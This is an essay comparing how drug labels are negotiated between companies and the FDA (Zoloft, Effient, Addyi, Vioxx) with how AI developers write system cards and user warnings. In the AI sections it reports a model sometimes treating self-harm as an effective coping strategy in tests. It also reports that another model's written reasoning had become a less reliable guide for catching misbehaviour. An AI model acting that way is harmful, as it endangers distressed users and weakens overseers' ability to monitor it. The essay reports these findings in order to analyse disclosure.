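# Who should decide what risk warnings accompany deployed AI models

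## What counts as a risk warning for a drug and for an AI model

A risk warning is text that accompanies a product and tells people about a harm it may cause. In the United States, the company that markets a prescription drug drafts its warnings, and a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), must approve the wording. Companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), usually decide for themselves which risks to describe, in what words and how prominently. Much of the text that accompanies an AI model discusses risk without telling people about a harm the model may cause, so anyone who wants AI warnings to work more like drug warnings needs a clear definition of a warning.

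Drug companies and AI companies both write about the risk of suicide. Zoloft is a brand of sertraline, an antidepressant approved in the US in 1991. Its label, the full prescribing information for doctors, opens with a summary called *Highlights of Prescribing Information*. In the August 2023 version, a box near the top of the summary warns of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. Further in, the label gives figures from pooled trials of several classes of antidepressant, with about 77,000 adults and more than 4,400 children. For every 1,000 patients under 18, 14 more had suicidal thoughts or behaviours on an antidepressant than on a placebo. The difference per 1,000 was 5 more among patients aged 18 to 24, 1 fewer among those aged 25 to 64, and 6 fewer among those 65 and over. The label directs doctors to watch patients closely in the first months and whenever the dose changes, to ask families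 to do the same, and to consider stopping the drug if a patient gets persistently worse.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests, known risks and safeguards. (Anthropic has since announced a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The card is more than 200 pages long, and pages 66 to 68 cover suicide and self-harm. In the main test, Anthropic's policy experts described a simulated user, another Claude model played that user over several turns, and the company scored each conversation against a rubric. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of the conversations, give or take 14 points. With the system prompt Anthropic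 uses on claude.ai, it did so in 94%. Reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes treated self-harm as an effective coping strategy, though always in replies that discouraged it.

The 60% figure does not describe what visitors to claude.ai experience, because such tests leave out the system prompt. Anthropic says it does this to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. But other businesses build products on the same model with their own system prompts, or with none.

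The executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card does not mention suicide. In the summary for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model's handling of suicide and self-harm had got worse in some respects. The summaries probably differ because they report changes from earlier models. Fable 5.1 did about as well as its predecessors, so there was no decline to report, and the summary left out a score that was still low. Zoloft's figures compare taking the drug with taking a placebo, which is what a doctor needs to decide whether to prescribe it at all. A comparison with an earlier model mostly helps someone who has already decided to use an AI model.

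### The parts of a warning

A complete warning has four parts: the hazard, how likely and severe the harm is, who is exposed to it, and what to do about it. The FDA recommends similar content in *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), its guidance for drug companies and agency reviewers. It asks for a short description of the reaction and its outcome, a numerical estimate of the risk, the known risk factors, and the steps that prevent or treat the reaction, but only when these are known and matter to a clinical decision. A good warning can therefore have acknowledged gaps. Zoloft's label, for instance, lists as unknown whether the added risk of suicidal thoughts continues beyond four months.

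Zoloft's text has all four parts, and the Fable 5.1 passage has some of them. The hazard is clear. There is a rate, but it measures the model's conduct with simulated users, so nobody can derive from it how often real people come to harm, or how badly. The people exposed are, by implication, users in distress on products whose builders have added no protection. Its advice is for those builders, whom Anthropic encourages to apply safeguards comparable to its own. A business that reads the passage, on page 68, has good reason to write a careful system prompt, but the people who use the finished product will never see it.

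Three other kinds of text are easy to confuse with warnings.

A disclosure reports a fact about the product and leaves readers to work out the danger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score for conversations about mental health rose from 0.273 for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 0.926 for the October version. OpenAI defines the score by whether the model avoided output that the company's own policy disallows, so it does not measure whether anyone was hurt. The company also cautions that the error rates do not represent average use, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attaches a similar caution to tests of how models treat teenagers. The cautions are right, since OpenAI built these tests out of hard cases, but they mean that a parent cannot tell from the scores how likely a bad answer is. Disclosures still matter, because without them no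 outsider could check whether a warning is accurate.

An instruction is a rule of use. For example, liquid Zoloft must be diluted in water, ginger ale, lemonade or one of a few other drinks, and the label gives this rule without describing any harm from taking it undiluted. Instructions work well when people follow them in situations the writer foresaw, but someone who does not know the reason for a rule cannot judge what to do in an unforeseen case.

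A disclaimer limits the maker's responsibility. The self-harm section of the Fable 5.1 card begins by stating that Claude is no substitute for professional advice or medical care. This is true and may be useful, but it doesn't identify a harm. Motive is a poor test of whether a sentence is a warning, because outsiders can rarely establish why a company included it and one sentence can be both a disclaimer and a warning. A better test is whether removing the sentence would deprive the reader of information about a danger.

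The best-known AI notice is hard to classify using these distinctions. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI needs a warning label before it's too late* quotes the small line at the bottom of the ChatGPT screen: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The line names a hazard, very loosely, and recommends an action, but it omits how often mistakes happen, how serious they get, and which users and questions are most at risk. A newcomer learns from it that the product makes mistakes, so it is more than a disclaimer, but it is only part of a warning.

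OpenAI had the data to write a fuller warning. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of short factual questions without web access, in which the slower reasoning model answered 40% wrong and the faster model 47%. Newer models have since replaced both, and ChatGPT searches the web by default, so these are not everyday error rates. Still, users who knew how often the models got such questions wrong from memory would have a much better idea of when to check an answer. A single line has to serve students, lawyers and people asking for recipes, and no one error rate fits them all. Drug labels have the same difficulty, and Zoloft's addresses it by listing the risk separately for four age groups.

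The FDA advises drug companies to replace uninformative phrases such as "use with caution" with a specific step, such as a lower dose or more frequent monitoring. The AI warning "Check important info" would probably fail that standard. Part of the Zoloft label also fails it, since it recommends caution in patients with seizure disorders or at risk of a particular heart rhythm disturbance. The guidance is not binding, and a label can evidently contain vague sentences even after a regulator approves it.

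### The ranks of warning on a drug label

A boxed warning, or "black box" warning, is the highest of several ranks of drug warning. The FDA reserves it for particular situations, and its intended reader is the prescriber. The *Washington Examiner* article, which calls for a "black box" warning for AI, is therefore wrong to suggest that every family filling a prescription sees one. Federal rules, published online by the government in the eCFR, fix the order of the label: the boxed warning near the top, then (after uses and doses) contraindications, warnings and precautions, and adverse reactions.

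| Rank | When it applies | On the Zoloft label |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Usually a harm so serious, relative to the benefit, that a prescriber must weigh it, or a serious harm that careful use can prevent or reduce | Suicidal thoughts and behaviours in children and young adults |
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | Use together with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class that includes some older antidepressants |
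| Warnings and precautions | Serious or otherwise clinically significant harms, with reasonable evidence that the drug causes them | Eleven entries, including serotonin syndrome, bleeding and seizures |
| Adverse reactions | Undesirable effects that have a reasonable association with the drug, mild ones included | Nausea, tremor, decreased appetite |

A drug label can list the same hazard at several levels of prominence. Suicidal thoughts, for example, appear both in the boxed warning and in a detailed entry under warnings and precautions. The box gives the entry's section number, so a doctor can go from a two-sentence warning to the trial figures.

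Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), a hazard belongs among a drug's warnings once there is reasonable evidence of a causal link, even if the link is not definitely established. A boxed warning ordinarily needs clinical data, but serious toxicity in animals can justify one where clinical data do not exist. Contraindications are stricter in that they require a known hazard, not a theoretical one.

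Whether a hazard belongs among a drug's warnings also depends on the drug's benefit. The FDA points out that nausea may belong there for a hay fever drug, because the illness is minor, but not for a cancer drug. The agency also wants companies to use emphasis sparingly, and the regulations limit the summary of a boxed warning to 20 lines. Position therefore matters, and a company that moved a hazard from the box into the list of adverse reactions would weaken the warning even if it kept every word.

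AI developers have more freedom than drug makers over where a warning appears. OpenAI opened the GPT-6 Astra card with a numbered list of the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety. Two of them concern a danger that has grown. Astra is the first of the company's models to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical, and the model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide for people trying to catch misbehaviour. The other five describe improvements and protections. OpenAI was candid to list those two dangers, and it repeated them in a shorter public page, *Safety overview* (2026). But OpenAI chose the seven items and their order, whereas Viatris, the company that Zoloft's label gives as the contact for side effects, cannot move the label's suicide warning to page 66 on its own.

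### Three AI documents and their readers

This comparison involves the FDA and the sponsor for drugs, and the developer and the deployer for AI models. The sponsor is the company that applies for and holds a drug's approval. The developer trains and releases a model, and a deployer is a business that builds a product on that model and offers it to users. Some companies are both, such as Anthropic, which develops Claude and runs claude.ai.

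Developers write and revise their own system cards, whose natural readers are researchers, journalists, officials and the technical staff of deployers. Anthropic wrote the Fable 5.1 card and ran most of the tests in it, while outside evaluators ran some. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its account of what its alignment tests could not establish, and on 22 September it corrected figures from a health test that it had set up wrongly. It recorded both changes in a public log.

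The usage policy consists mainly of the developer's rules on what its model may and may not be used for. Deployers and users must follow these rules. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets extra requirements for high-risk uses and for businesses that serve minors. Such a rule may exist because of a danger, but a deployer can follow it without learning how large the danger is.

A user notice appears in the product, either on screen or in the model's answers. Examples are the line at the bottom of ChatGPT and a reply that points a distressed person to a helpline. Whoever runs the product controls most of this text, which means the developer in its own app and the deployer elsewhere. The user notice is the only one of the three documents that an ordinary user can be expected to read, and it tends to contain the least information.

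The main reader of a drug label is a doctor, who is trained to interpret a risk of 14 in 1,000 and can apply it to the patient in the room. Zoloft's label also has a section on what to discuss with patients and refers to a separate Medication Guide. A deployer sits between maker and user, roughly as a doctor does, but seldom examines anyone individually. People who use a developer's own chatbot have nobody in between. This difference makes the short on-screen text more important for AI than the sticker on the bottle is for drugs, and is a reason not to copy the drug label wholesale.

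### Drafting, final say, revision and blame

"Who decides on a warning?" contains several questions, and they can have different answers.

A sponsor drafts a drug label, but the FDA has the final say before approval if the two disagree about the text. The developer of an AI model normally both drafts the warning and has the final say, so a dispute over how to describe a risk can be settled entirely within one company. Outsiders may supply evidence without gaining any power over the wording. External evaluators of Fable 5.1, for example, contributed to Anthropic's risk judgements, but Anthropic still decided what the card said. The two roles can also be separated for AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed in MIT News' *3 Questions* that developers and deployers write the first labels for medical AI and that someone validate the claims before deployment.

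Whoever drafts a warning tends to have more influence than one might expect, because the drafter knows the product best and chooses what the reviewer responds to. A reviewer can more easily object to a sentence on the page than notice one that is missing. A regulator that has not seen the underlying tests gains little from having final say over the text.

Evidence about a drug or a model keeps arriving after release, so somebody must have the authority, or the duty, to change the warning. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a new warning on a drug label as soon as reasonable evidence links the drug to a significant hazard. This kind of duty specifies when the warning must change, but not whether the company may change it immediately or must wait for permission. A slow approval process can delay a warning that both the company and the regulator want.

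The party responsible for a missing warning need not be the one that had the final say over warnings. Suppose a business builds a companionship app on Fable 5.1, writes no safety instructions into its system prompt, and gives users only a one-line warning about possible mistakes. A user in crisis then receives a reply that treats self-harm as something that works. The developer had measured this weakness and published it on page 68. The deployer could have read that page, and it controlled the only warning the user saw.

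## How a drug's label is negotiated between company and regulator

A company may start drafting a drug's label as soon as the drug is ready for its first test in people, years before the FDA decides whether to approve it. The company may ask the agency to comment on parts of the draft before applying for approval, as the FDA labelling official Eric Brodsky explained in *Prescription Drug Labeling* (2022). A company that knows early which sentences it wants on the label can design its trials to support them.

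### From draft to approval letter

The application must include the proposed label, with notes that tie each statement to the evidence for it. Livornese, Clissold and Torrente (2021), three lawyers who represent drug companies, say in *When FDA Makes You An Offer You Can't Refuse* that doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists spend many months writing the label with specialists in marketing and in getting insurers to pay. The company then submits it in two forms, according to *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). One is a PDF whose notes link to the source documents. The other is a Word file without the notes, where the company and regulator record proposals and counterproposals until they agree.

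The company has little freedom over the label's layout. Section 201.57 of the federal drug regulations sets a fixed order of sections, which is compulsory for all new drugs approved since June 2001, according to the FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources*. Within 74 days of receiving an application, FDA staff check the draft against 41 points of format, as *CDER's Review of Prescribing Information* (Brodsky, 2017) describes. That leaves the company and the FDA to negotiate which section a hazard belongs in and how to word it.

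Meanwhile a team of FDA specialists reviews the evidence. The FDA's *Guidance for Review Staff and Industry*, from 2005, lists medicine, toxicology, chemistry, statistics and clinical pharmacology among the usual disciplines. In the first weeks the team can send the draft label to the offices that handle drug safety and drug marketing. The label matters to the marketing reviewers because a company's advertisements must convey the risks on it. In a standard ten-month review, the team meets by the end of month five to compare findings. Staff may meet again one to three weeks after that meeting to identify the label's biggest problems. The team completes its individual reviews by the end of month eight.

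Most of the negotiation over wording happens late in the review, because reviewers can't settle what a label should contain until they have decided what the trials found. The FDA aims to send its comments, with reasons for any major change, a little after the start of the ninth month, which leaves about seven weeks, though RAPS gives the usual interval as four to six. The company and the FDA then exchange marked-up drafts, and hold calls or meetings if there is time. During this period FDA staff must not tell the company which decision they plan to make, so the company negotiates the wording of a warning without official assurance of approval.

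If the FDA approves the drug, it attaches the final label to its approval letter. In a 2026 letter about a change to an existing approval, the FDA approved the drug for use "as recommended in the enclosed agreed-upon labeling". Brodsky likewise described the wording as an agreement between the company and the FDA official who signs the letter. Both sides must agree to the label at this stage, but the FDA has the final say because it can refuse to sign, and the company cannot sell the drug without that signature.

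### A sentence on the Effient label

The FDA publishes parts of its review files, which sometimes show both what a company asked for and what it got. On 26 December 2007, Eli Lilly applied for approval of Effient (prasugrel), a drug that prevents blood clots, which it had developed with Daiichi Sankyo. The application covered patients who had suffered a heart attack or unstable chest pain and were having a narrowed artery opened. *Summary Review* (Ellis Unger, 2009), an FDA deputy division director's assessment of the application, reproduces the text Lilly proposed for the label's section on approved uses. It ended with the claim that Effient "has been shown to reduce the rate of a combined endpoint" of cardiovascular death, nonfatal heart attack or nonfatal stroke.

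A combined endpoint counts a patient who suffers any of the listed events. Researchers use one because each event alone may be too rare to measure well, but a drug can succeed on the combination by preventing only one of the three. Effient's benefit came almost entirely from preventing nonfatal heart attacks. In the company's studies, 7% of patients on Effient had one, against 9.1% on the rival drug Plavix, while death rates were similar, as Medical Xpress (2009) reported when the FDA approved Effient. A doctor who read only Lilly's sentence could reasonably have concluded that the drug also prevented strokes and deaths.

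The approved label corrects that impression with a further sentence, which attributes the advantage mainly to fewer heart attacks, with "no difference on strokes and little difference on CV [cardiovascular] death". This wording comes from the label of a generic version, reproduced by Medthority, a website for health professionals. Lilly's sentence was accurate and followed an accepted pattern, since Plavix's label, which Unger quoted, also claimed benefits on combined endpoints. The comparison doesn't prove who wrote the addition or that Lilly resisted it, and Lilly may have given the same breakdown further down its draft, in the account of the trial. But the company had little commercial reason to volunteer the qualification next to its main claim, where a doctor is most likely to notice it.

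Although the sentence is about benefit, it affects how a doctor reads the warning. The approved label, Eli Lilly's *EFFIENT- prasugrel hydrochloride tablet, film coated*, has a boxed warning of significant and sometimes fatal bleeding. It rules out use in patients with active bleeding or a past stroke, and generally advises against use in patients 75 and over. A doctor who believed Effient prevented strokes and deaths would accept a higher risk of bleeding than one who knew the benefit was fewer heart attacks. A company can therefore make a risk look more acceptable by describing the benefit vaguely, without changing the warning.

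The file also suggests how many people contribute to a label. Unger drew on reviews by more than a dozen colleagues, and the FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Review* (2008) for the same drug, which covers just one discipline, has a chapter of detailed labelling recommendations. Unger's review gives a target date of 26 June 2008, but the FDA approved Effient on 10 July 2009, and changes continued until that day, according to *Effient Approval Was Prolonged, But FDA Requirements May Help Sponsors*, a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet.

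### What each side can hold back

The FDA's strongest threat is delay. If it declines to approve an application in its present form, the company must go through another review cycle and loses sales in the meantime. Livornese and colleagues complained that some FDA divisions exploit this by withholding their edits to important sections until just before the decision date, then telling the company there is no time for discussion. The company can accept the edits and get its approval, or argue and probably wait. Many companies accept, and some then ask their lawyers to appeal but learn that they can't, because the FDA treats the label change as voluntary.

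The lawyers also alleged that the weaker the scientific case for an edit, the later it tends to arrive. They based this on accounts from their clients, which are companies that wanted different wording. Their complaint that talks often start too late is easier to believe, since the FDA's own desk guide for reviewers warns of it. Companies also seem to be held to a stricter standard for giving reasons than the agency is. FDA guidance tells them to explain clearly why they depart from the agency's recommended wording. The agency intends to explain its own major changes too, but the lawyers said marked-up drafts often came back with no explanation. The agency had some interest in the problem, since Brodsky ended his 2017 talk by asking companies how often they received a rationale for substantial revisions.

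The FDA's leverage helps it get these late edits accepted whether or not they are good for patients. A rushed edit may add a necessary warning that the company would have weakened over several weeks of negotiation, or a poor sentence that a short conversation would have improved.

The sponsor's main advantage, besides writing the first draft, is that it knows more about the drug. It designed and ran the trials, and the FDA learns much of what it knows about a new drug from the company. Late in Effient's development, for example, Lilly discovered a chemical reaction that converted up to 86% of the drug's salt form into a form that the body absorbs less well when stomach acid is low. FDA scientists then had to judge whether this mattered, and concluded that it did not appear to affect safety or effectiveness. The agency can still check a good deal for itself. Its inspectors visited three of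 the trial's clinical sites, which they chose because they were the largest in their countries or continents and had the results most favourable to Effient.

The sponsor also knows the FDA's deadline, because the agency commits to target dates in return for the fees companies pay towards the cost of reviews. A company that holds out on a disputed sentence can hope that reviewers will give in so that they can finish on time. But the deadline puts at least as much pressure on the company, and Effient's year-long delay suggests that the FDA will miss a target if it has enough unresolved questions.

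The AI Now Institute, a research group that examined the FDA as a possible model for regulating AI, concluded that the agency's power is greatest before a drug enters the market and drops significantly afterwards. An AI regulator that could not delay a model's release would start from the weaker position.

Addyi (flibanserin), a drug for low sexual desire in women, went through both stages. FDAnews' *Addyi Sexual Desire Drug Received Dissent From Reviewers Before Approval* recounts that the FDA rejected it in 2010 and again in 2013. One concern was that it might cause dangerously low blood pressure and fainting in people who drank alcohol. The company's alcohol study had 25 participants, 23 of them men. In June 2015 the sponsor, Sprout Pharmaceuticals, itself proposed a scheme requiring certification for doctors and pharmacies that supplied the drug, according to an FDA review of the plan.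 The agency approved Addyi that August over some reviewers' objections. BioCentury's *Flibanserin regulatory update* (2015) reported that the label had a boxed warning about alcohol and a contraindication for patients who drink it.

Sprout had offered restrictions when it needed approval, but by 2019 it wanted the boxed warning removed altogether. The two sides failed to agree, and the FDA ordered a change on its own terms, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Squashes Sprout's Attempt To Remove Boxed Warning From Addyi Label*. Sprout appealed and partly won. The FDA kept the boxed warning, with advice to wait at least two hours after drinking before taking the drug, but dropped the blanket contraindication with alcohol, as Pink Sheet's *Sprout’s Addyi Loses Blanket Alcohol Contraindication And REMS Distribution Restrictions* (2019) reported. The FDA agreed that new studies since 2015 justified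 part of the change.

The FDA could issue that order only because Congress had given it the power in 2007. The agency acknowledged in a text on OMB.report that, before then, negotiations over changes to an existing label often dragged on and it had few ways to end them. The long argument over heart risks on the label of the painkiller Vioxx took place during this period. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, described the problem in *Comments on preemption argument* (2003) and the internal emails that followed it. He wrote in June 2003 that the agency controls the text of labels and has final authority over it, but complained in the same email that a company could "stonewall" on changes it disliked. He gave the example of one that had been negotiating for months after a study found signs of life-threatening side effects.

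### Which way companies push

Jenkins was commenting on a draft policy by the FDA's own lawyers. The draft favoured pre-emption, the rule that federal law can block state requirements, including some lawsuits over missing warnings. One of its arguments was that fear of being sued gives companies "incentives to include exaggerated statements of risk information". If that were true, a regulator would mainly need to stop companies from warning too much.

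Jenkins replied that, in his experience, sponsors more often objected to how prominent the FDA wanted a warning to be, and would "suggest alternative language that lessens the impact of the warning". He wrote that it was not unusual for them to argue strongly that a hazard could go among the ordinary warnings or precautions instead of in a box. He could not recall a sponsor ever asking for a boxed warning that the FDA thought unwarranted. In August he added that a recent dispute over a boxed warning had required Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, to intervene.

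He believed most companies tried to present risk information in a way that would not put their product at a disadvantage to competitors, but did not deliberately try to obscure the risks. The FDA sometimes accepted their arguments for a less prominent warning.

Companies have a commercial motive to resist boxed warnings. When the FDA approved Effient, the stock analyst Les Funtleyder told reporters that a boxed warning could still limit sales somewhat, even though the box had lost some of its meaning as it became more common. (In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (2026), Bindel and Seifert counted 626 drugs with one.) A company has more reason to resist if its rivals have no box. Drug Topics reported that researchers at the University of Ioannina in Greece studied the 20 top-selling drug classes of 2008 and found that boxed warnings differed between drugs of the same class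 in nine of them. Of the 15 boxed warnings that differed, ten appeared on the labels of similar drugs only as ordinary text, and five did not appear there at all. Some of these discrepancies may reflect real differences between the drugs, or delays in updating labels. In either case, the company whose drug has the box can complain to the FDA that similar drugs don't.

Jenkins conceded that some sponsors had asked for a "laundry list" of adverse events on the label, and that a few insisted they needed it as protection against lawsuits. Many others readily accepted the FDA's preference for listing only events that were reasonably frequent and plausibly due to the drug. He suspected that some sponsors wanted more events listed because a company has lighter duties to report new cases of an event to the FDA once it is on the label. FDA staff comments on a June 2003 version of the draft similarly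 describe companies that wanted to promote their drugs fully, without well-founded risk information that their advertisements would have to convey, yet sought more entries in the list of adverse reactions because of the reporting rules.

Both accounts can therefore be right about different parts of the label. A company may want a serious hazard to be less prominent and the list of minor ones to be longer, and both changes make the serious hazard harder to notice. In the same draft, the FDA's lawyers objected that long lists dilute the information doctors can use. A regulator that judged a label by how many risks it mentioned would overlook how hard the serious ones were to find.

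Jenkins had an unusually good view of these negotiations, and he was writing to colleagues, apparently with no thought of publication. But his evidence has limits. He was writing from memory and in opposition to a policy. The head of an office also tends to hear about the disputes that his staff could not resolve, so he would have been less likely to remember a sponsor that proposed a strong warning at the outset. Neither he nor the lawyers he criticised counted how often companies had asked for stronger or weaker warnings, though the FDA's files of old drafts would have been a good source.

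The emails became public in October 2008, shortly before the Supreme Court heard a major case on pre-emption, through *FDA Career Staff Objected to Agency Preemption Policies*, a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *Supreme Court Asked To Consider Congressional Staff Report* that the full committee had not issued the report, and that it described the concerns of two officials. The second official was Jane Axelrad, the drug centre's associate director for policy. The passage the report quotes from her repeats, nearly word for word, an email that Jenkins had sent her the day before, so it is not a separate set of observations on this point. She did send it to the FDA's chief counsel as the view of the whole drug centre, which suggests that colleagues agreed with Jenkins.

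The FDA warned in the introduction to its 2006 rule on label format that state lawsuits could lead companies to propose "defensive labeling", with unsubstantiated warnings that would discourage doctors from prescribing useful drugs.

### The same drugs in Europe

The basic arrangement is similar in the European Union. For a medicine that needs approval across the whole EU, the company drafts a summary of product characteristics, whose contents European law prescribes. Experts from national agencies assess it for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose committee gives an opinion on the drug and the text. The European Commission then grants approval, with the agreed text attached.

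US and European labels nevertheless differ, most visibly in emphasis. Europe has no direct equivalent of the US boxed warning. *Comparison of the US Package Insert and the EU Summary of Product* (2012), a poster from a Rutgers University programme, compared the documents for nine drugs. The European texts contained the same severe warnings as the American boxes but displayed them less prominently. The sample is small, but the finding is what one would expect from the two formats.

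A larger study, *A systematic comparison of hepatobiliary adverse drug reactions in FDA and EMA* labels, covered liver risks for 549 drugs. The US and European labels differed on whether to warn of liver damage for 8.7% of the drugs, and on whether to rule out patients with liver disease for 21.3%. Part of the second gap is probably a difference in how firmly the regulators word a warning, not in how they judge the hazard. According to *Inconsistencies and Ambiguities in Liver-Disease-Related Contraindications*, US labels contain fewer outright bans on use in liver disease because they tend to put the advice among the warnings, with details on when to lower the dose or avoid the drug, and leave the decision to the doctor.

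Comparing US labels with European ones also gives an indirect check on the claim about lawsuits, since fear of litigation is often said to be greater in the US. *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* (2014) compared the labels of 40 drugs in Denmark and the United States. Of all the adverse reactions listed, 39% appeared only in the US text and 8% only in the Danish one. The researchers suggested that American companies might list too many reactions to protect themselves in legal disputes, but they did not investigate this, and different listing rules could produce the same gap. If lawsuits are the cause, the excess is in the long lists of adverse reactions, where Jenkins had also seen companies ask for more.

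## Drug warnings that companies softened or delayed

Softening a warning means changing its words, placement or timing so that a risk seems smaller than the evidence available at the time supported. A mild warning alone doesn't prove softening, because the evidence may have been thin when the company and the FDA agreed on the text, or the drug may have turned out to be more dangerous than either had reason to expect. So identifying softening requires comparing the published text with what the company and the regulator knew at that date.

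This test judges a label by the evidence available at the time, so a trial that finished in 2004 cannot show that a 2002 label was misleading, and a company cannot excuse a weak label with reassuring results that arrived later. Motive is irrelevant, and regulators can fail the test as easily as companies. The test is hard to apply because it requires rejected drafts, internal reviews and company emails, which usually become public only through lawsuits and congressional investigations. The well-documented cases are therefore mostly drugs that caused serious harm, and they don't show how often ordinary labels are too mild.

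Softening takes five main forms:

- **Lower placement** puts a hazard in a less prominent section of the label than the evidence justifies.
- **Hedged wording** expresses more doubt than the evidence leaves.
- **Delay** keeps a warning off the label after the company and regulator have the evidence for it. Some delay is unavoidable, since, as Jenkins pointed out in his emails, new risk information takes time to reach the label even when the company is diligent.
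- **An offsetting benefit claim** puts a reassuring statement next to the hazard.
- **Omission** leaves out the hazard, or the figure that would tell a doctor how large it is.

### Vioxx before the warning

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to be a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. Older anti-inflammatory drugs, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block both COX-1, an enzyme that protects the stomach lining and helps blood clot, and COX-2, an enzyme that promotes painful inflammation. In theory, a drug that blocked only COX-2 would relieve pain with fewer ulcers and less bleeding.

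The same selectivity suggested a danger to the heart. During development, researchers found that Vioxx greatly reduced the body's output of by-products of prostacyclin, which prevents clots, but not those of thromboxane, which promotes them. The study's chief investigator, Garret FitzGerald, hypothesised that this imbalance could cause heart attacks and strokes. According to Judge Payne's opinion for a New Jersey appeals court in *John McDarby v. Merck & Co., Inc.* (2008), Merck acknowledged a theoretical risk of this kind when it applied for approval in November 1998. The opinion draws on Merck's internal documents, but it largely leaves out the company's defence because Payne was setting out the facts that could support a jury's verdict against Merck.

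Maria Villalba, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found more heart and clotting problems among patients on Vioxx than among those on a placebo, with a trend towards more of these problems in longer trials. But the events were few, and the trials differed in dose and length. She concluded that it was "impossible to answer with complete certainty" whether Vioxx raised the risk, and that a larger database was needed. The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, the date of her report, with no heart warning on the label.

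Senators asked about this at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004. Senator John Breaux said he would not have taken the drug if he had known both that the FDA had approved it and that the agency's reviewer had this doubt. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, agreed with him that the concern in 1999 had been theoretical and not "evidentiary". She added that the database of 5,000 patients was large for a new drug and that it was reassuring that the data had not shown a risk.

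Kweder's answer is reasonable, though few of those patients had taken Vioxx for long. Bruce Psaty, a professor at the University of Washington, testified that only 371 patients had taken the 12.5 mg dose for a year or more, and 381 the 25 mg dose. Gilhooley (2007), a former FDA lawyer, argued in the law review article *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* that regulators should consider disclosing such theoretical concerns in some way. The 1999 label is at most a borderline case of omission. The evidence probably did not yet justify a warning, but a sentence about what the trials were too small to settle would have been accurate.

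### The VIGOR trial

Merck had already begun a larger trial, VIGOR, to test whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to either 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, or a standard dose of naproxen. The median patient took the drug for nine months. The trial had no placebo group because patients in constant pain could not reasonably go untreated for that long.

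Vioxx did protect the stomach. In the Vioxx group, 16 patients had a perforation, an obstruction or major bleeding, against 37 in the naproxen group. But 45 patients on Vioxx had a serious clotting event, against 19 on naproxen, and Villalba counted 20 heart attacks against 4. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, told PBS that members of the agency's advisory committee later argued about whether the stomach complications or the heart attacks were worse to suffer.

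Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, saw the problem immediately, writing on 9 March 2000 that "the CV [cardiovascular] events are clearly there." Merck reported the result to the FDA and issued a press release on 27 March. But it described the result as fewer clotting events on naproxen, which it said was consistent with naproxen's ability to stop blood cells from clumping together, as aspirin does.

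Without a placebo group, VIGOR could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. Merck had some evidence for its view that naproxen had prevented them. A laboratory study had found that naproxen, taken twice a day, strongly inhibited clotting. In two trials Merck was running in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, those on Vioxx had no more heart trouble than those on a placebo.

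But Villalba calculated that, for this explanation to hold, naproxen would have had to cut serious clotting events by 58%, more than the medical literature reported for any drug of that type. Shari Targum, another FDA medical officer, pointed out in December 2000 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the idea. On 31 January 2001, Scolnick told senior colleagues that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for the whole difference. Five days later he wrote that, with all the data in, he was no longer worried. His emails are consistent with a sincere belief that Vioxx was safe, but they show that Merck knew its explanation was unproven.

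### Fourteen months of negotiation

In June 2000 Merck applied to add the VIGOR results to Vioxx's label, mainly because of the stomach benefit. In August it asked the FDA to speed up its review, arguing that an ordinary one would delay "important safety information", meaning the finding that Vioxx was safer for the stomach. The FDA refused because it wanted outside experts to consider Vioxx together with its rival Celebrex. On 8 February 2001 its advisory committee recommended that the label include the heart findings as well. Berman (2021), a critical study of the episode, argued that even this committee avoided its responsibility to acknowledge the increased risk.

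The FDA and Merck then negotiated until April 2002. In March 2005, Kweder told another Senate committee that Merck had "rejected many of our proposals" and that the agency had rejected many of Merck's (*F.D.A. Official Admits 'Lapses' on Vioxx*, The New York Times, 2005). She did not list the rejected proposals, but later lawsuits revealed some of them.

Merck's October 2000 draft attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen. In March 2001, Merck proposed putting the heart result under "Precautions", then a separate, less serious section than "Warnings". Fox News' *Merck Exec* reported that David Anstice, who ran Merck's North American business, confirmed this request in court. The FDA wanted stronger text. Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005) reported that when a colleague called the agency's proposed warning "ugly",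 Scolnick replied that it was "ugly cubed" and called the regulators "bastards". He told the jury that he regretted the words.

Merck set out the agreed text in a letter to doctors signed by Yates (2002), one of its vice-presidents.

| Point | Merck's drafts of 2000 and 2001, from Payne | Label of April 2002, from Yates |
|---|---|---|
| Section for the heart result | Precautions | Precautions, with tables of results under Clinical Studies |
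| The result | Heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen | 45 serious clotting events on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen, largely because of heart attacks |
| Explanation | "consistent with the known anti-platelet effects of naproxen" | None; significance "unknown" |
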